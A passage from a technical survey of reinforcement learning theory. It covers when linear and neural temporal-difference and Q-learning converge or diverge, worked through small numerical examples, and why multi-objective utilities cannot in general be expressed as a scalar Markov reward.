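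### Policies that follow the estimates

An agent that looks for the best policy changes its behaviour as its estimates change, so A and b change too. The on-policy method for this task is SARSA(0), which uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The agent usually follows an ε-greedy policy: it takes a random action with small probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

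*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (Gordon, 2000) proves that the weights of linear SARSA(0) cannot diverge if the policy changes only between runs. Under any one policy, SARSA(0) is TD(0) applied to state-action pairs, so it moves the weights towards that policy's fixed point. There are finitely many ε-greedy policies, so some sphere contains all their fixed points. Far enough outside this sphere, the average update moves the weights inwards under any of these policies.

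The weights may keep moving within the sphere without ever settling. This can happen when each of two policies has its fixed point in the region where the other is greedy. Gordon acknowledged that his bound was too loose to give much reason to think the estimates are useful.

*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) describes what can happen inside such a region. It gives the example of a single weight θ whose average update is −1 when θ is positive and +1 otherwise. With shrinking steps, θ approaches zero, but the update never becomes zero. The usual differential equation has no solution that starts at zero, so Gopalan and Thoppe replace it with a differential inclusion, which allows any mixture of the velocities on the two sides of a boundary. At θ = 0, these mixtures include a velocity of zero, so the weight can stay there. In a learning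 agent, the two sides correspond to different greedy policies, so the weights can converge while the policy keeps switching.

Their main example has two states, two actions and two weights, and the features can represent Q\* exactly. They ran a linear version of the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari games, three times from the same starting weights, for which the greedy policy was already optimal. One run converged to Q\*, another to a worse policy, and the third ended up switching between two suboptimal policies.

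To explain this, Gopalan and Thoppe divided the space of weights into four regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the average update moves the weights towards that policy's fixed point. If that point lies inside the region, the weights can get stuck there. If the average updates on both sides of a boundary push the weights towards it, the weights slide along the boundary until the two updates cancel. The analysis covers an idealised algorithm that draws states from the current policy's long-run distribution and omits DQN's frozen targets.

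In another of their examples, learning always converges to the same fixed point, so neither more data nor another run would help. The greedy policy at that point is the worst of the four possible policies.

### Why linear Q-learning need not diverge

Researchers long believed that Q-learning with linear features could diverge to infinity, and with fixed update frequencies it can. In 2024 Sean Meyn proved that the weights remain bounded if the agent explores in a suitable way. A forerunner of that paper, *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023), analyses the same kind of exploration, called a tamed Gibbs policy. With probability ε the agent draws its action from a fixed distribution. Otherwise it chooses action a with a probability proportional to

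exp(κQ(s, a)/√(1 + ‖θ‖²))

With a large κ and a small ε, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, which is also the action that the maximum in the target selects, so the data are almost on-policy. Dividing by the size of the weights keeps the policy from becoming ever greedier as the weights grow. Once the weights are large, doubling them hardly changes the policy.

A variant of the two-state example with one state and two actions shows the effect. The actions have features 1 and 2, both give a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. For positive θ the maximum estimate is 2θ, so the arithmetic is the same as before. If the agent chooses between the actions uniformly at random, the average update is 1.5 + 0.2θ and θ grows without limit. With κ = 5, ε = 0.1 and uniform exploration, the agent takes the action with feature 1 about 6 per cent of the time once θ is large, far below the one-third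 threshold for divergence. The weight then settles at about 5.9, which gives estimates of 5.9 and 11.7 for actions whose true values are both 10.

Liu and colleagues added a rate to this result without modifying the algorithm. The influence of the starting weights on the expected squared size of the weights dies out, leaving a constant that depends on the discount factor, the numbers of states and actions, and the largest reward and feature. They also cite a 2023 result by Kane and colleagues, who showed that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when Q\* is linear in the given features, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case.

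### No solution, or two

Even when the weights stay bounded, the projected Bellman equation with a maximum need not have exactly one solution. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, gave a complete account of the case with one weight, a non-negative feature and a fixed exploratory policy. In terms of rewards, the average update is

- b − (R − γR₊)θ for θ ≥ 0
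- b − (R − γR₋)θ for θ < 0

Here b is the average product of feature and reward, and R is the average squared feature. R₊ is the average product of the current feature and the largest feature available in the next state, and R₋ uses the smallest instead. The formula changes at θ = 0 because the largest feature gives the highest estimate when θ is positive, and the smallest does when θ is negative.

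For negative θ the line always slopes downwards. If γR₊ is less than R, it also slopes downwards for positive θ, so there is one solution and the weight moves towards it. If γR₊ is greater than R, the line slopes upwards for positive θ, and the graph is a V with its lowest point at height b. There is then no solution if b is positive, and there are two if b is negative.

The example with one state and two actions shows both cases. If the agent chooses evenly at random, R = 2.5, R₊ = 3 and R₋ = 1.5, so with γ = 0.9 the slopes are −1.15 and +0.2. When both rewards are 1, b = 1.5 and the average update is never zero. When both are −1, the solutions are θ ≈ −1.3 and θ = 7.5. The first attracts the weight and the second repels it, so a weight that starts above 7.5 grows without limit. Even the stable solution gives estimates of −1.3 and −2.6, whereas both true values are −10. (Mehta and Meyn use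 costs instead of rewards. Their printed proposition has the signs of these two cases reversed, but their formula and graphs agree with the version here.)

A tamed Gibbs policy guarantees that at least one solution exists, and Q-learning with a single weight then converges to one of finitely many solutions. With two weights, the theory does not rule out endless cycling. Mehta and Meyn also found that there can still be two solutions even when the features can represent the true Q-function.

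They constructed an example with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75. One feature is the true Q-function, and the other is the Q-function for a second, invented set of costs. The weights (1, 0) are exactly right, but with κ = 20 and ε = 0.001 there is another solution near (0, 1). At (0, 1) the agent follows the policy that is best for the invented costs, which differ from the true costs only for the actions this policy avoids. The agent therefore almost never sees evidence against its estimates, and its TD errors average almost zero. Solving the Bellman equation with the published numbers gives an expected discounted cost of about 6.6 from the first state under this policy, against 2.9 under the best one.

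Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from a starting point between the two solutions, and about half the runs reached each one. A fixed random policy led to the correct weights from every starting point, although fixed exploration can diverge in the one-weight case. The tamed Gibbs policy ensures stability in both cases but can settle on the wrong answer here. Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains why the fixed policy succeeds. They suggest running the algorithm several times and keeping the policy that performs best.

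### Repairs and their price

Several modified algorithms prevent divergence, but they often change the answer. The two-state example makes the differences concrete. With a reward of 1 at every step, γ = 0.9 and equal updates in both states, the results are:

| Method | Limit of θ | Estimates (true values: 10 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Best least-squares fit | 6 | 6 and 12 |
| TD(0) | none, unstable | none |
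| Residual gradient | −0.88 | −0.88 and −1.76 |
| Gradient TD | −7.5 | −7.5 and −15 |
| TD(0) with regularisation, η = 0.3 | 15 | 15 and 30 |
| TD(0) with regularisation, η = 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 and 3.8 |
| TD(0) with frozen targets | none, unstable | none |

Baird proposed the residual-gradient method as a remedy. TD(0) adjusts the weights as if the target were fixed, whereas this method also accounts for how the target changes with the weights. It replaces the feature φ(s) in the update with φ(s) − γφ(s′), which makes the algorithm true gradient descent on the squared Bellman error. For a fixed policy and linear features, it cannot diverge if the steps are small enough.

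Small Bellman errors do not guarantee accurate values, as the table shows. When transitions are random, the residual gradient method also needs a model or a second independent sample of the next state, because a squared error from one sample includes the random variation of the next estimate. The method can also learn slowly. In state 2 of the example, TD(0) reduces the error in θ by an amount proportional to 4(1 − γ), but the residual gradient reduces it by an amount proportional to 4(1 − γ)², which is 100 times slower when γ = 0.99. With a maximum in the target, the method also loses its guarantee of converging to the right answer. Mehta and Meyn found two stationary points for it in their two-weight example.

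Sutton and colleagues introduced gradient TD methods in 2008 and 2009. These methods reduce only the part of the Bellman error that the features can represent, using a second set of weights and usually a second step size. For a fixed policy, they converge to the solution of Aθ = b even when TD(0) would move away from it. But the accuracy bound for that solution assumes on-policy frequencies. With other frequencies, the solution can be very poor, as with the −7.5 in the example.

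Regularisation subtracts ηθ from the average update, which pulls the weights towards zero. The example is stable if η exceeds 0.2, but the limit then depends heavily on η. Mehta and Meyn conclude that it remains unclear how well the resulting policy performs after such changes to the objective.

### Frozen targets

DQN computes its targets from an old copy of the weights, which it replaces only after a fixed number of updates. Freezing the target removes the immediate feedback that caused the growth in state 1, but the feedback returns with each new copy. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, determined when the procedure is stable for the average, noise-free updates. With one weight and a fixed policy, each period of m updates multiplies the error by

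a + (1 − αC)ᵐ(1 − a)

C is the average squared feature, and a is the factor by which the error changes if the agent fits each frozen target exactly. With m = 1 the expression describes ordinary learning, and as m grows it approaches a.

In the two-state example, C = 2.5 and a = 1.08. With α = 0.1, the factor is 1.02 for m = 1 and about 1.076 for m = 10, so longer periods do not help. Baird's star differs because its features can fit any target exactly, and each exact fit shrinks the error by at least the factor γ. Wu and colleagues proved that with features this rich and a mild further condition, TD learning converges if the agent makes enough updates between copies.

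Frozen targets can also destabilise a method that works without them. Suppose the feature in state 2 is −2 instead of 2, and 95 per cent of the updates are in state 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.2, ordinary TD(0) multiplies the error by 0.46 per update. Fitting the frozen targets exactly multiplies it by a ≈ −1.33, so each fit overshoots and leaves a larger error. Learning becomes unstable when the agent waits eight or more updates between copies of its weights.

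For Q-learning, the maximum selects different policies at different times, so there is one matrix for each policy instead of a single factor. Lee's test requires that the errors shrink exponentially under every possible sequence of these matrices. If the step size is small enough for the agent to fit a frozen target, there are four cases:

| Exact fitting passes the test | Ordinary linear Q-learning passes | Guaranteed to converge |
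|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | m = 1 and all sufficiently long periods |
| yes | no | all sufficiently long periods |
| no | yes | m = 1, while sufficiently long periods fail the test |
| no | no | neither m = 1 nor long periods, though one in between may work |

Where the guarantee applies, the weights converge to the exact solution of the projected Bellman equation. Earlier analyses of frozen targets for linear Q-learning added regularisation or limits on the estimates, and their guarantees allowed for a remaining error. A designer usually cannot run the test in advance, because the matrices contain the unknown transition probabilities. Failing the test also does not prove divergence, since the agent may never encounter the worst sequence of policies. Lee proved similar results for targets that gradually follow the current weights.

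With a table, frozen targets are always stable for step sizes up to 1, but they can slow learning. Each period of m updates multiplies the error by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)ᵐ. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, each ordinary update reduces the error by 5 per cent, while a period of five updates reduces it by about 10 per cent in total. These figures leave out noise, which a longer period helps to average out. In *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) analysed this trade-off for tables and proved that no constant period is optimal. A constant period requires more data, by a logarithmic factor, than a schedule that adapts during learning.

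## Non-linear value estimates and the conditions that keep them stable

A linear value estimate is guaranteed to be stable when the agent evaluates a fixed policy on data from that same policy. A neural network has no such guarantee, even with the same data. The proof for linear estimates fails for networks at the projection step, which replaces the target with a function the estimate can represent.

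### What a flat family of estimates guarantees

A value function over three states is a point in three-dimensional space, with one coordinate per state. A linear estimate with two features can represent only points on a plane through the origin. A non-linear estimate with two parameters usually covers a curved surface, and one with a single parameter traces a curve.

Let V\* be the true value function of the policy, and let M = D(I − γP), where P is the matrix of transition probabilities and D is the diagonal matrix of the long-run share of time spent in each state. If each state has its own table entry, the mean dynamics of TD(0) are dV/dt = −M(V − V\*). The matrix M is positive definite, so the velocity always has a component towards V\*, but it can also have a sideways component because M need not be symmetric.

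An agent with parameters θ can move its estimate only in the directions that a change of parameters allows. If J(θ) is the matrix of derivatives of the state values with respect to the parameters, the mean dynamics become

dθ/dt = −J(θ)ᵀM(V(θ) − V\*)

For a linear estimate, J is the constant feature matrix Φ. If V\* lies in the plane, so does the error V − V\*. The agent can therefore move along the error, and the projection keeps the part of the update that reduces it. If V\* lies outside the plane, the same argument works with TD learning's fixed point in place of V\*.

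When the value estimates that an approximator can represent form a curve, an update can move the estimate only along the curve's tangent. If the tangent is nearly perpendicular to the error, projecting the update onto it removes most of the component that points towards V\* and keeps the component perpendicular to the error.

### The three-state spiral

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built their divergent example on this sideways component. Three states form a cycle, and at each step the chain either stays where it is or moves to the next state, with equal probability. All rewards are zero, so all true values are zero. The agent learns from the chain's own path.

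If the estimates are (1, 0, −1), their averages over the next state are (0.5, −0.5, 0). As a vector in three-dimensional space, the averages are half as long as the estimates and point 60 degrees away from them. The same is true for any estimates that sum to zero. Discounting shortens the vector further, so the targets are much closer to the correct answer than the estimates are, but lie in a different direction.

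The estimate has a single parameter θ and follows a spiral in the plane of functions that sum to zero. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Two Time-scale TDC with General Smooth Function Approximation* (2021), which uses the example to test a modified algorithm, has a convenient formula for such families. With simple constants it is

V(θ) = e^(0.05θ) [a cos(0.866θ) + b sin(0.866θ)], where a = (1, 0, −1) and b = (1, −2, 1)/√3

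Each full turn raises θ by about 7.3 and enlarges all the estimates by 44 per cent. In the other direction, as θ falls, the spiral closes in on the correct values. At θ = 0 and with γ = 0.9, the quantities in the TD(0) update are:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average target | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Average TD error | −0.55 | −0.45 | 1 |
| Derivative of the estimate with respect to θ | 0.55 | −1 | 0.45 |

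TD(0) multiplies each error by the derivative below it. The average of the three products is about 0.2, so θ rises and the estimates move outwards along the spiral. The result is the same at every other point except for its scale, and the mean dynamics are dθ/dt ≈ 0.2e^(0.1θ). The speed roughly doubles with each turn, and θ reaches infinity at about time 50.

If the spiral wound the other way, the average update at θ = 0 would be about −0.25, and the estimates would shrink to zero.

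Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their function "somewhat contrived" and presented the example as a warning, not as a ban on non-linear estimates. They left open whether neural networks could diverge in this way. They analysed only the mean dynamics and gave no rigorous proof for the random algorithm. Their companion paper notes that the function is infinitely differentiable, so the divergence is not caused by a lack of smoothness.

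Brandfonbrener and Bruna generalized the chain example by proving that whenever M has a non-real eigenvalue, some family of estimates makes the mean dynamics diverge from every starting point. With n states, the dynamics can diverge even when the family has enough parameters to move in n − 1 independent directions.

### Reversible chains

A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it makes each transition as often as the opposite one. A random walk along a corridor is reversible, but the three-state cycle is not, because it never goes backwards. A two-state chain must enter each state as often as it leaves, so it is always reversible, and the spiral therefore needs a third state.

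In a reversible chain M is symmetric. Yann Ollivier proved in 2018, as Brandfonbrener and Bruna recount, that the mean dynamics of TD(0) are then gradient descent for any differentiable estimate. With e = V − V\*, the quantity that decreases is half of

(1 − γ) Σ d(s) e(s)² + (γ/2) Σ d(s) p(s′ | s) (e(s) − e(s′))²

The first sum penalises errors, and the second penalises differences between the errors of successive states. Since the total cannot rise, the value estimates stay bounded, but they can end up in a local minimum far from the best available estimate.

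Without reversibility, TD(0) is generally not gradient descent on any objective, because the derivative of a gradient is a symmetric matrix and M is not symmetric.

A value estimate can converge even when the chain is only partly reversible. Brandfonbrener and Bruna let the three-state chain move backwards with probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.23, and found that the spiral estimate converged once the probability was high enough. If the chain stays put half of the time, the spiral above stops diverging at a backward probability of about 0.22, below the 0.25 at which the chain becomes fully reversible.

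Using k rewards before the next estimate, instead of one, has a similar effect. In their experiment, the spiral converged with k = 3. Each step of averaging turns the estimates by 60 degrees, so three steps turn them by 180 degrees. The target is then directly across zero from the estimate, so updates no longer move the estimate sideways.

Brandfonbrener and Bruna turned this trade-off into a theorem. The matrix JJᵀ, known as the tangent kernel, describes how the estimate responds to a desired change in the state values. Its condition number is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. A high number means that the estimate moves easily in some directions and hardly at all in others. The chain has a reversibility coefficient,

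ρ = min (‖SV‖² + ‖MV‖²) / ‖KV‖²

where S and K are the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of M, and the minimum is over all non-zero V. If the condition number is below ρ for all parameter values, the mean dynamics converge to the true values from any starting point.

ρ is infinite for a reversible chain and about 8.9 for the three-state cycle with γ = 0.9. The spiral's condition number is infinite because one parameter cannot move an estimate in three independent directions. More generally, the theorem requires at least as many parameters as states, so it does not cover the estimates that large problems need, which have fewer parameters than states. A practitioner would also need to know the transition probabilities to compute ρ and to bound the condition number over all possible weights.

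Longer returns relax the requirement quickly. For the three-state cycle, the paper's bound guarantees convergence for condition numbers up to about 490 with k = 5, and up to about 3.7 million with k = 10. Longer returns also make the target noisier, which the mean dynamics leave out.

### Networks that scale with their weights

Another result from Brandfonbrener and Bruna covers homogeneous estimates on any finite chain to which the linear theorem applies. An estimate is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by cʰ, for some fixed h. Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x), have this property if they contain no constant terms. For example, doubling all the weights of a three-layer network multiplies its output by eight.

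Shrinking all the weights in proportion therefore moves the estimate straight towards zero. The agent always has this direction available, whereas the spiral runs almost perpendicular to it. The squared length of the weight vector changes according to

½ d‖θ‖²/dt = −h VᵀM(V − V\*)

The term VᵀMV is at least (1 − γ)‖V‖², and VᵀMV\* is at most ‖V‖ times the norm of the average rewards, ‖r‖. So the weights shrink whenever ‖V‖ exceeds ‖r‖/(1 − γ). The norm of the estimates therefore cannot stay above this bound by any fixed margin forever.

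This is weaker than convergence, and even than boundedness. The estimates must keep coming back to the bound or close to it, but the theorem does not limit how far they stray in between. A second version does limit this if large weights always produce large outputs. Ordinary networks with several layers don't meet that condition, because setting one layer to zero makes the output zero however large the other weights are.

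The bound is also loose. With rewards of typical size 1 and γ = 0.99, it equals 100, which is as large as the true values can be, so a network that satisfies it may be no more accurate than one that outputs zero everywhere. To improve on this, Brandfonbrener and Bruna added a linear estimate to the network's output. The error then keeps returning to at most about 2/(1 − γ) times the error of the best linear estimate. The basic bound for linear TD(0) alone is half as large, so the theorem gives no evidence that the network helps.

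### Very wide networks

A non-linear network can also be stable because its output is almost linear in its weights over the range that learning covers. In the one-state example, whose true value is 10, suppose the estimate is V = c(w² − 1), starting from w = 1. The larger c is, the less w has to change, and the closer V is to linear over that range. If c = 1, w has to reach 3.32, and the slope of V more than triples on the way. If c = 100, w only has to reach 1.049, and the slope changes by 5 per cent.

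Agazzi and Lu proved in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (2019) that TD learning converges in this regime, known as lazy training. They multiplied the estimate by a large scale factor and reduced the updates to match. If the agent can initially move its estimate in every direction, which requires at least as many parameters as states, the estimates approach the true values exponentially fast. With fewer parameters, they approach a nearby fixed point. The error at that point has the same kind of bound as in the linear theorem, with the network's initial derivatives as the features and an extra term that vanishes as the scale grows.

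Wide networks enter this regime without deliberate scaling. Agazzi and Lu showed that a common random initialisation of a network with one hidden layer of N units amounts to a scale factor of √N. Qi Cai and co-authors obtained a related result in 2019 for very wide networks. According to Brandfonbrener and Bruna, the network in that result has one hidden layer, only the first layer learns, and convergence needs an extra assumption about the stationary distribution.

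Agazzi and Lu also tested the spiral, shifted so that the initial estimate was zero and the true value function lay at the centre. Learning diverged with a scale factor of 1 and converged with a factor of 100. At the larger scale, the part of the spiral near the starting point is almost a straight line, and learning settles at a fixed point on it. Solving for that point shows that it is no closer to the true values than the initial estimate was.

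Near-linearity also prevents a network from learning features. Training an ordinary network changes its hidden units so that they respond to properties of the state that help predict value. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that each hidden unit responds to almost the same inputs as it did at random initialisation. In effect, training only adjusts how the network combines these initial features.

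A different scaling, called mean-field, makes the output the average of the hidden units' contributions and lets the weights change enough to form new features. For infinitely many units, Agazzi and Lu proved that if learning converges, it converges to the true values, but they did not prove that it converges. Their result assumes that the units can jointly approximate any value function and that their initial weights are sufficiently spread out. They concluded that the guarantee for lazy models comes with a limited ability to represent functions.

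### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Many analyses of TD learning assume that the dependence between states of the chain decays exponentially with the number of steps between them. Sridhar and Johansen (2025), in *TD(0) Learning converges for Polynomial mixing and non-linear functions*, allow the dependence between states k steps apart to decay only as k^(−β), with β > 1. They argue that this better describes environments with bottlenecks or rare rewards. Their theorem for non-linear estimates bounds the distance from the weights to a stationary point θ\* by a term of order t^(−β/2) plus a power of the step size.

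The theorem's listed assumptions limit the size of each update and how abruptly it changes with the weights. They don't restrict the update's direction, and the spiral example fails because its updates point the wrong way. The appendix adds the missing condition, monotonicity, which requires that the average update never point away from θ\*. For linear TD, the positive definite matrix A guarantees the stronger property that the average update always has a component towards θ\*.

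Monotonicity alone does not imply the stated conclusion. An average update that is always perpendicular to the direction toward θ\* satisfies monotonicity, yet the weights then circle θ\* forever. The appendix lemma therefore shows only that one part of the error stays bounded. The argument meant to show that this part shrinks limits the length of each update, again without regard to its direction.

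Neural networks raise a further difficulty because swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. If the original weights are stationary, so are the swapped weights, and training that starts at one set need not approach the other. The theorem therefore does not establish convergence for neural networks, and Sridhar and Johansen list deep networks as future work.

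*Finite-Time Analysis of Actor-Critic Methods with Deep Neural Network Approximation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an actor-critic method, which is closer to practice. One network (the actor) chooses actions, and a second (the critic) estimates their value. The actor learns from the critic's TD errors, which indicate which actions turned out better than expected. Both networks learn at every step from a single run, and states and actions can be continuous. The goal is to maximize average reward per step, without discounting.

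They proved that after T steps, the squared gradient of the actor's performance, averaged over the run, is at most of order (log T)²/√T, plus a term proportional to the smallest error the critic could achieve. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy would bring little improvement, but a better policy may still exist. On a simulated pendulum, the measured gradient fell with an exponent of −0.51, close to the predicted −0.5.

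Like some analyses of linear TD, the analysis by Chen and colleagues confines the weights to a bounded region, here a ball of fixed radius around the critic's initial weights. It removes an error term from an earlier analysis by Tian and co-authors that disappeared only for infinitely wide networks. The ball keeps the critic near its random initialisation, so the network must still be wide enough for a good solution to lie inside it.

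Two of their assumptions largely take the place of linearity. The first requires that a value function differ from the best one in proportion to the distance between their weights. Because of the symmetry between hidden units, this can hold only if the ball is too small to contain two equivalent versions of the best network.

The second is an inequality, meant to express sufficient exploration, that must hold for every policy and every critic:

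⟨V, D(I − P)V⟩ ≥ λ‖V‖², with λ > 0

The angle brackets denote the sum, or integral, over states of the product of two functions. With discounting, the linear proof obtained a similar inequality from the factor 1 − γ. Without discounting, the inequality fails for any critic that gives every state the same non-zero value, because V − PV is then zero however well the agent explores. A network with sigmoid units, which the paper allows, can be such a critic when all its hidden weights are zero. The ball may exclude those weights, but the inequality must still hold for every critic in the ball.

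| Work | Assumption in place of linearity | Could a practitioner check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sridhar and Johansen | Updates have bounded size | Clipping the updates would enforce it, but changes the algorithm |
| Sridhar and Johansen | Updates change gradually with the weights | Yes, for smooth units and bounded weights |
| Sridhar and Johansen | A stationary point exists, and the average update never points away from it | No, this concerns all possible weights and depends on unknown transition probabilities |
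| Chen and colleagues | Bounded inputs, smooth units, random normal initial weights | Yes, by design, though this excludes ReLUs |
| Chen and colleagues | The best critic weights change smoothly as the policy changes | No, the best weights are unknown |
| Chen and colleagues | Moving away from the best weights changes the value function in proportion | Only in part: tests can find violations but cannot rule them out |
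| Chen and colleagues | The exploration inequality holds for every policy and critic | No, although a single constant critic is enough to refute it |
| Chen and colleagues | One limit on the critic's smallest achievable error covers all policies | No, the true values are unknown |

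## Several rewards at once and the limits of a single number

The convergence theorems apply to any fixed reward that is a single number, but many tasks have several objectives. A delivery robot may have separate scores for speed, energy use and safety, and its designers may not have decided how much extra energy it should use to save a minute. With a vector reward, the agent receives a list of k numbers at each step, one per objective. The return G = (G₁, …, Gₖ) contains the discounted sum of rewards for each objective, and J(π) is the list of expected returns under policy π.

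Lists have no built-in order, so neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) is larger. A utility function u orders lists by turning each into one number. The shape of u determines whether the resulting objective fits the form that the algorithm maximises.

### Linear weights

The simplest utility is a weighted sum with fixed weights w. If rₜ is the list of rewards at step t, then

w·G = w·r₁ + γ w·r₂ + γ² w·r₃ + …

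The right-hand side is the ordinary return for the scalar reward w·r, so every theorem about scalar rewards applies unchanged. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) therefore treats this case as equivalent to standard reinforcement learning.

Some outcomes are never chosen under a weighted sum of rewards, whatever the weights. Suppose the agent chooses once among three actions with returns (10, 0), (0, 10) and (3, 3). With weights w and 1 − w, they score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 3. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so (3, 3) is never chosen. Yet (3, 3) is Pareto optimal, meaning no other choice improves one objective without making another worse. On a plot of the Pareto-optimal returns, it lies in a concave region, below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward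 is not enough*, point out that no linear weighting favours solutions in such regions.

This limitation disappears for expected returns if the agent may randomise. Tossing a coin between the first two actions gives expected returns of (5, 5), which beats (3, 3) on both objectives. Expected returns are linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so the set of expected returns it can achieve by randomising is convex. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that every Pareto-optimal randomised policy is optimal for some weights, but that linear weights can miss some policies that are Pareto-optimal among deterministic ones. Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, relied on a 2023 proof of this convexity by Lu and co-authors when they trained one network to turn any set of weights into a robot controller.

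An algorithm may not find a policy even if that policy is optimal for some weights. With equal weights, the coin toss scores 5, but so do both pure actions and every other mixture of them. Maximising the weighted sum therefore cannot single out the balanced mixture.

### Utility of each run or of the average

When outcomes are random, a non-linear utility can apply at two different points. Expected scalarised return (ESR) computes the utility of each run and then averages, which gives E[u(G)]. Scalarised expected return (SER) averages the returns first and then computes the utility, which gives u(E[G]). If the utility is the smaller of two returns, the results are:

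| Option | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (0, 10) and (10, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Certain (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |

Every run of the coin toss leaves one objective with nothing, so the utility of every run is 0. On average, however, each objective receives 5. ESR therefore ranks the certain option first, and SER ranks the coin toss first.

For any concave utility, such as the smaller of two returns, ESR is never higher than SER. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) states this inequality as its concavity assumption. For the larger of two returns, which is convex, ESR is never lower than SER, and the coin toss scores 10 under ESR and 5 under SER. The two are always equal if the utility is linear.

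ESR suits decisions where each run matters by itself, such as treating a single patient, while SER suits cases like a fleet of robots whose owner looks only at yearly totals. The dent in the trade-off curve matters again under ESR, because no single run of the coin toss yields (5, 5).

### Why the Bellman recursion fails

The Bellman equation splits a return into the first reward and the rest, and evaluates the rest on its own. A non-linear utility does not allow this. In the earlier example of speed and safety, adding up the minimum at each step did not give the smaller of the two totals.

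Under ESR, the best next action can depend on rewards already received. For example, suppose a run has two steps and no discounting. The first reward is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and both lead to the same state, where the agent chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1). An agent that remembers the first reward can pick the other one and always reach a utility of 1. If the policy depends only on the current state, the agent picks the missing reward half of the time, whatever probabilities it uses, and its average utility is 1/2.

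Under SER, a policy without memory does equally well in this example, because tossing a coin gives it expected returns of (1, 1). But the best action in one state depends on what the agent does in others. Suppose the agent enters room A or room B with equal probability, and each room offers (10, 0) or (0, 10). Taking (10, 0) in room A is ideal if the agent takes (0, 10) in room B, since the average is then (5, 5). If it takes (10, 0) in both rooms, the utility is 0. The agent therefore can't compute a value for room A from only what happens after entering it.

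The contraction argument also fails. Suppose an algorithm stores a list of estimates for each action and builds its target from the action whose smallest entry is highest. If the lists are (10, 3) and (3.1, 10), it uses the second. Raising the 3 to 3.2 makes it use the first, so the list in the target jumps from (3.1, 10) to (10, 3.2). Changing one estimate by 0.2 therefore changes the target by up to 6.9 before discounting, whereas the proof for tables allows at most 0.2. If the algorithm instead compares actions by a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1, individual entries can still jump, but the weighted total cannot change by more than the estimates do. Vector-valued Q-learning may still work without this guarantee, but experiments would have to show whether it does.

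### Which rankings a scalar reward can express

A designer might hope to encode a non-linear utility in some cleverly chosen scalar reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that this is impossible in the following sense. Take any rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ. Suppose some scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action produces the same ranking, with the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor. Then a weighted sum of the original rewards,

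R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a),

also produces it. A scalar Markov reward can therefore express a multi-objective ranking only if the ranking is a linear weighting.

The proof describes each policy π by a list m(π) of discounted visit counts, one for each pair of state and action. The expected return for any reward is then a linear function of m(π). Two policies with the same J₁, …, Jₖ must tie in the ranking, so their scalar returns must be equal as well. The visit counts of all policies fill a region with an interior, and what a linear function does around one interior point determines what it does everywhere. The scalar return therefore depends on the visit counts only through J₁, …, Jₖ, and a linear function with this property is a weighted sum of them, up to a constant that does not affect the ranking. (The paper's lemma describes the region as open, which is not true at its edges,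 where the deterministic policies lie. The proof works with any interior point.)

The simplest case has one state and two actions, with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the agent takes the first action with probability p and γ = 0.9, the smaller of the two expected returns is 10 times the smaller of p and 1 − p, which peaks at p = 1/2. The expected return under any scalar reward is a straight line in p, so it cannot peak there.

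Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four objectives:

- maximise the smallest expected return (max-min)
- maximise the first return and use the second only to break ties, and so on (lexicographic order)
- reach as many thresholds as possible
- maximise one return while keeping another above a threshold, which engineers often handle with an adjustable multiplier.

None of these has an equivalent scalar reward, except in degenerate cases, for example when one objective is the smallest under every policy.

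The theorem is about rewards that must rank all policies correctly. It is much easier to find a reward that only identifies the best one. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a reward of 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for all others makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

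Even the weaker requirement can fail if the best policy has to randomise. In the one-state example, a scalar reward makes p = 1/2 optimal only if it makes every p optimal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the same argument to an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk within a limit. The animal's best policy may be to forage half of the time, but every scalar reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

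Skalse and Abate's intuition for their result is that a max-min agent's best choice may depend on the rewards it has already received. That explanation fits ESR better than it fits their theorem, which concerns expected returns. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) note in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, if the agent may randomise, some memoryless policy is optimal for any utility of expected returns that never falls when a return rises. Under SER, a scalar reward cannot reproduce the curvature of the utility.

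### The dispute over scalar reward

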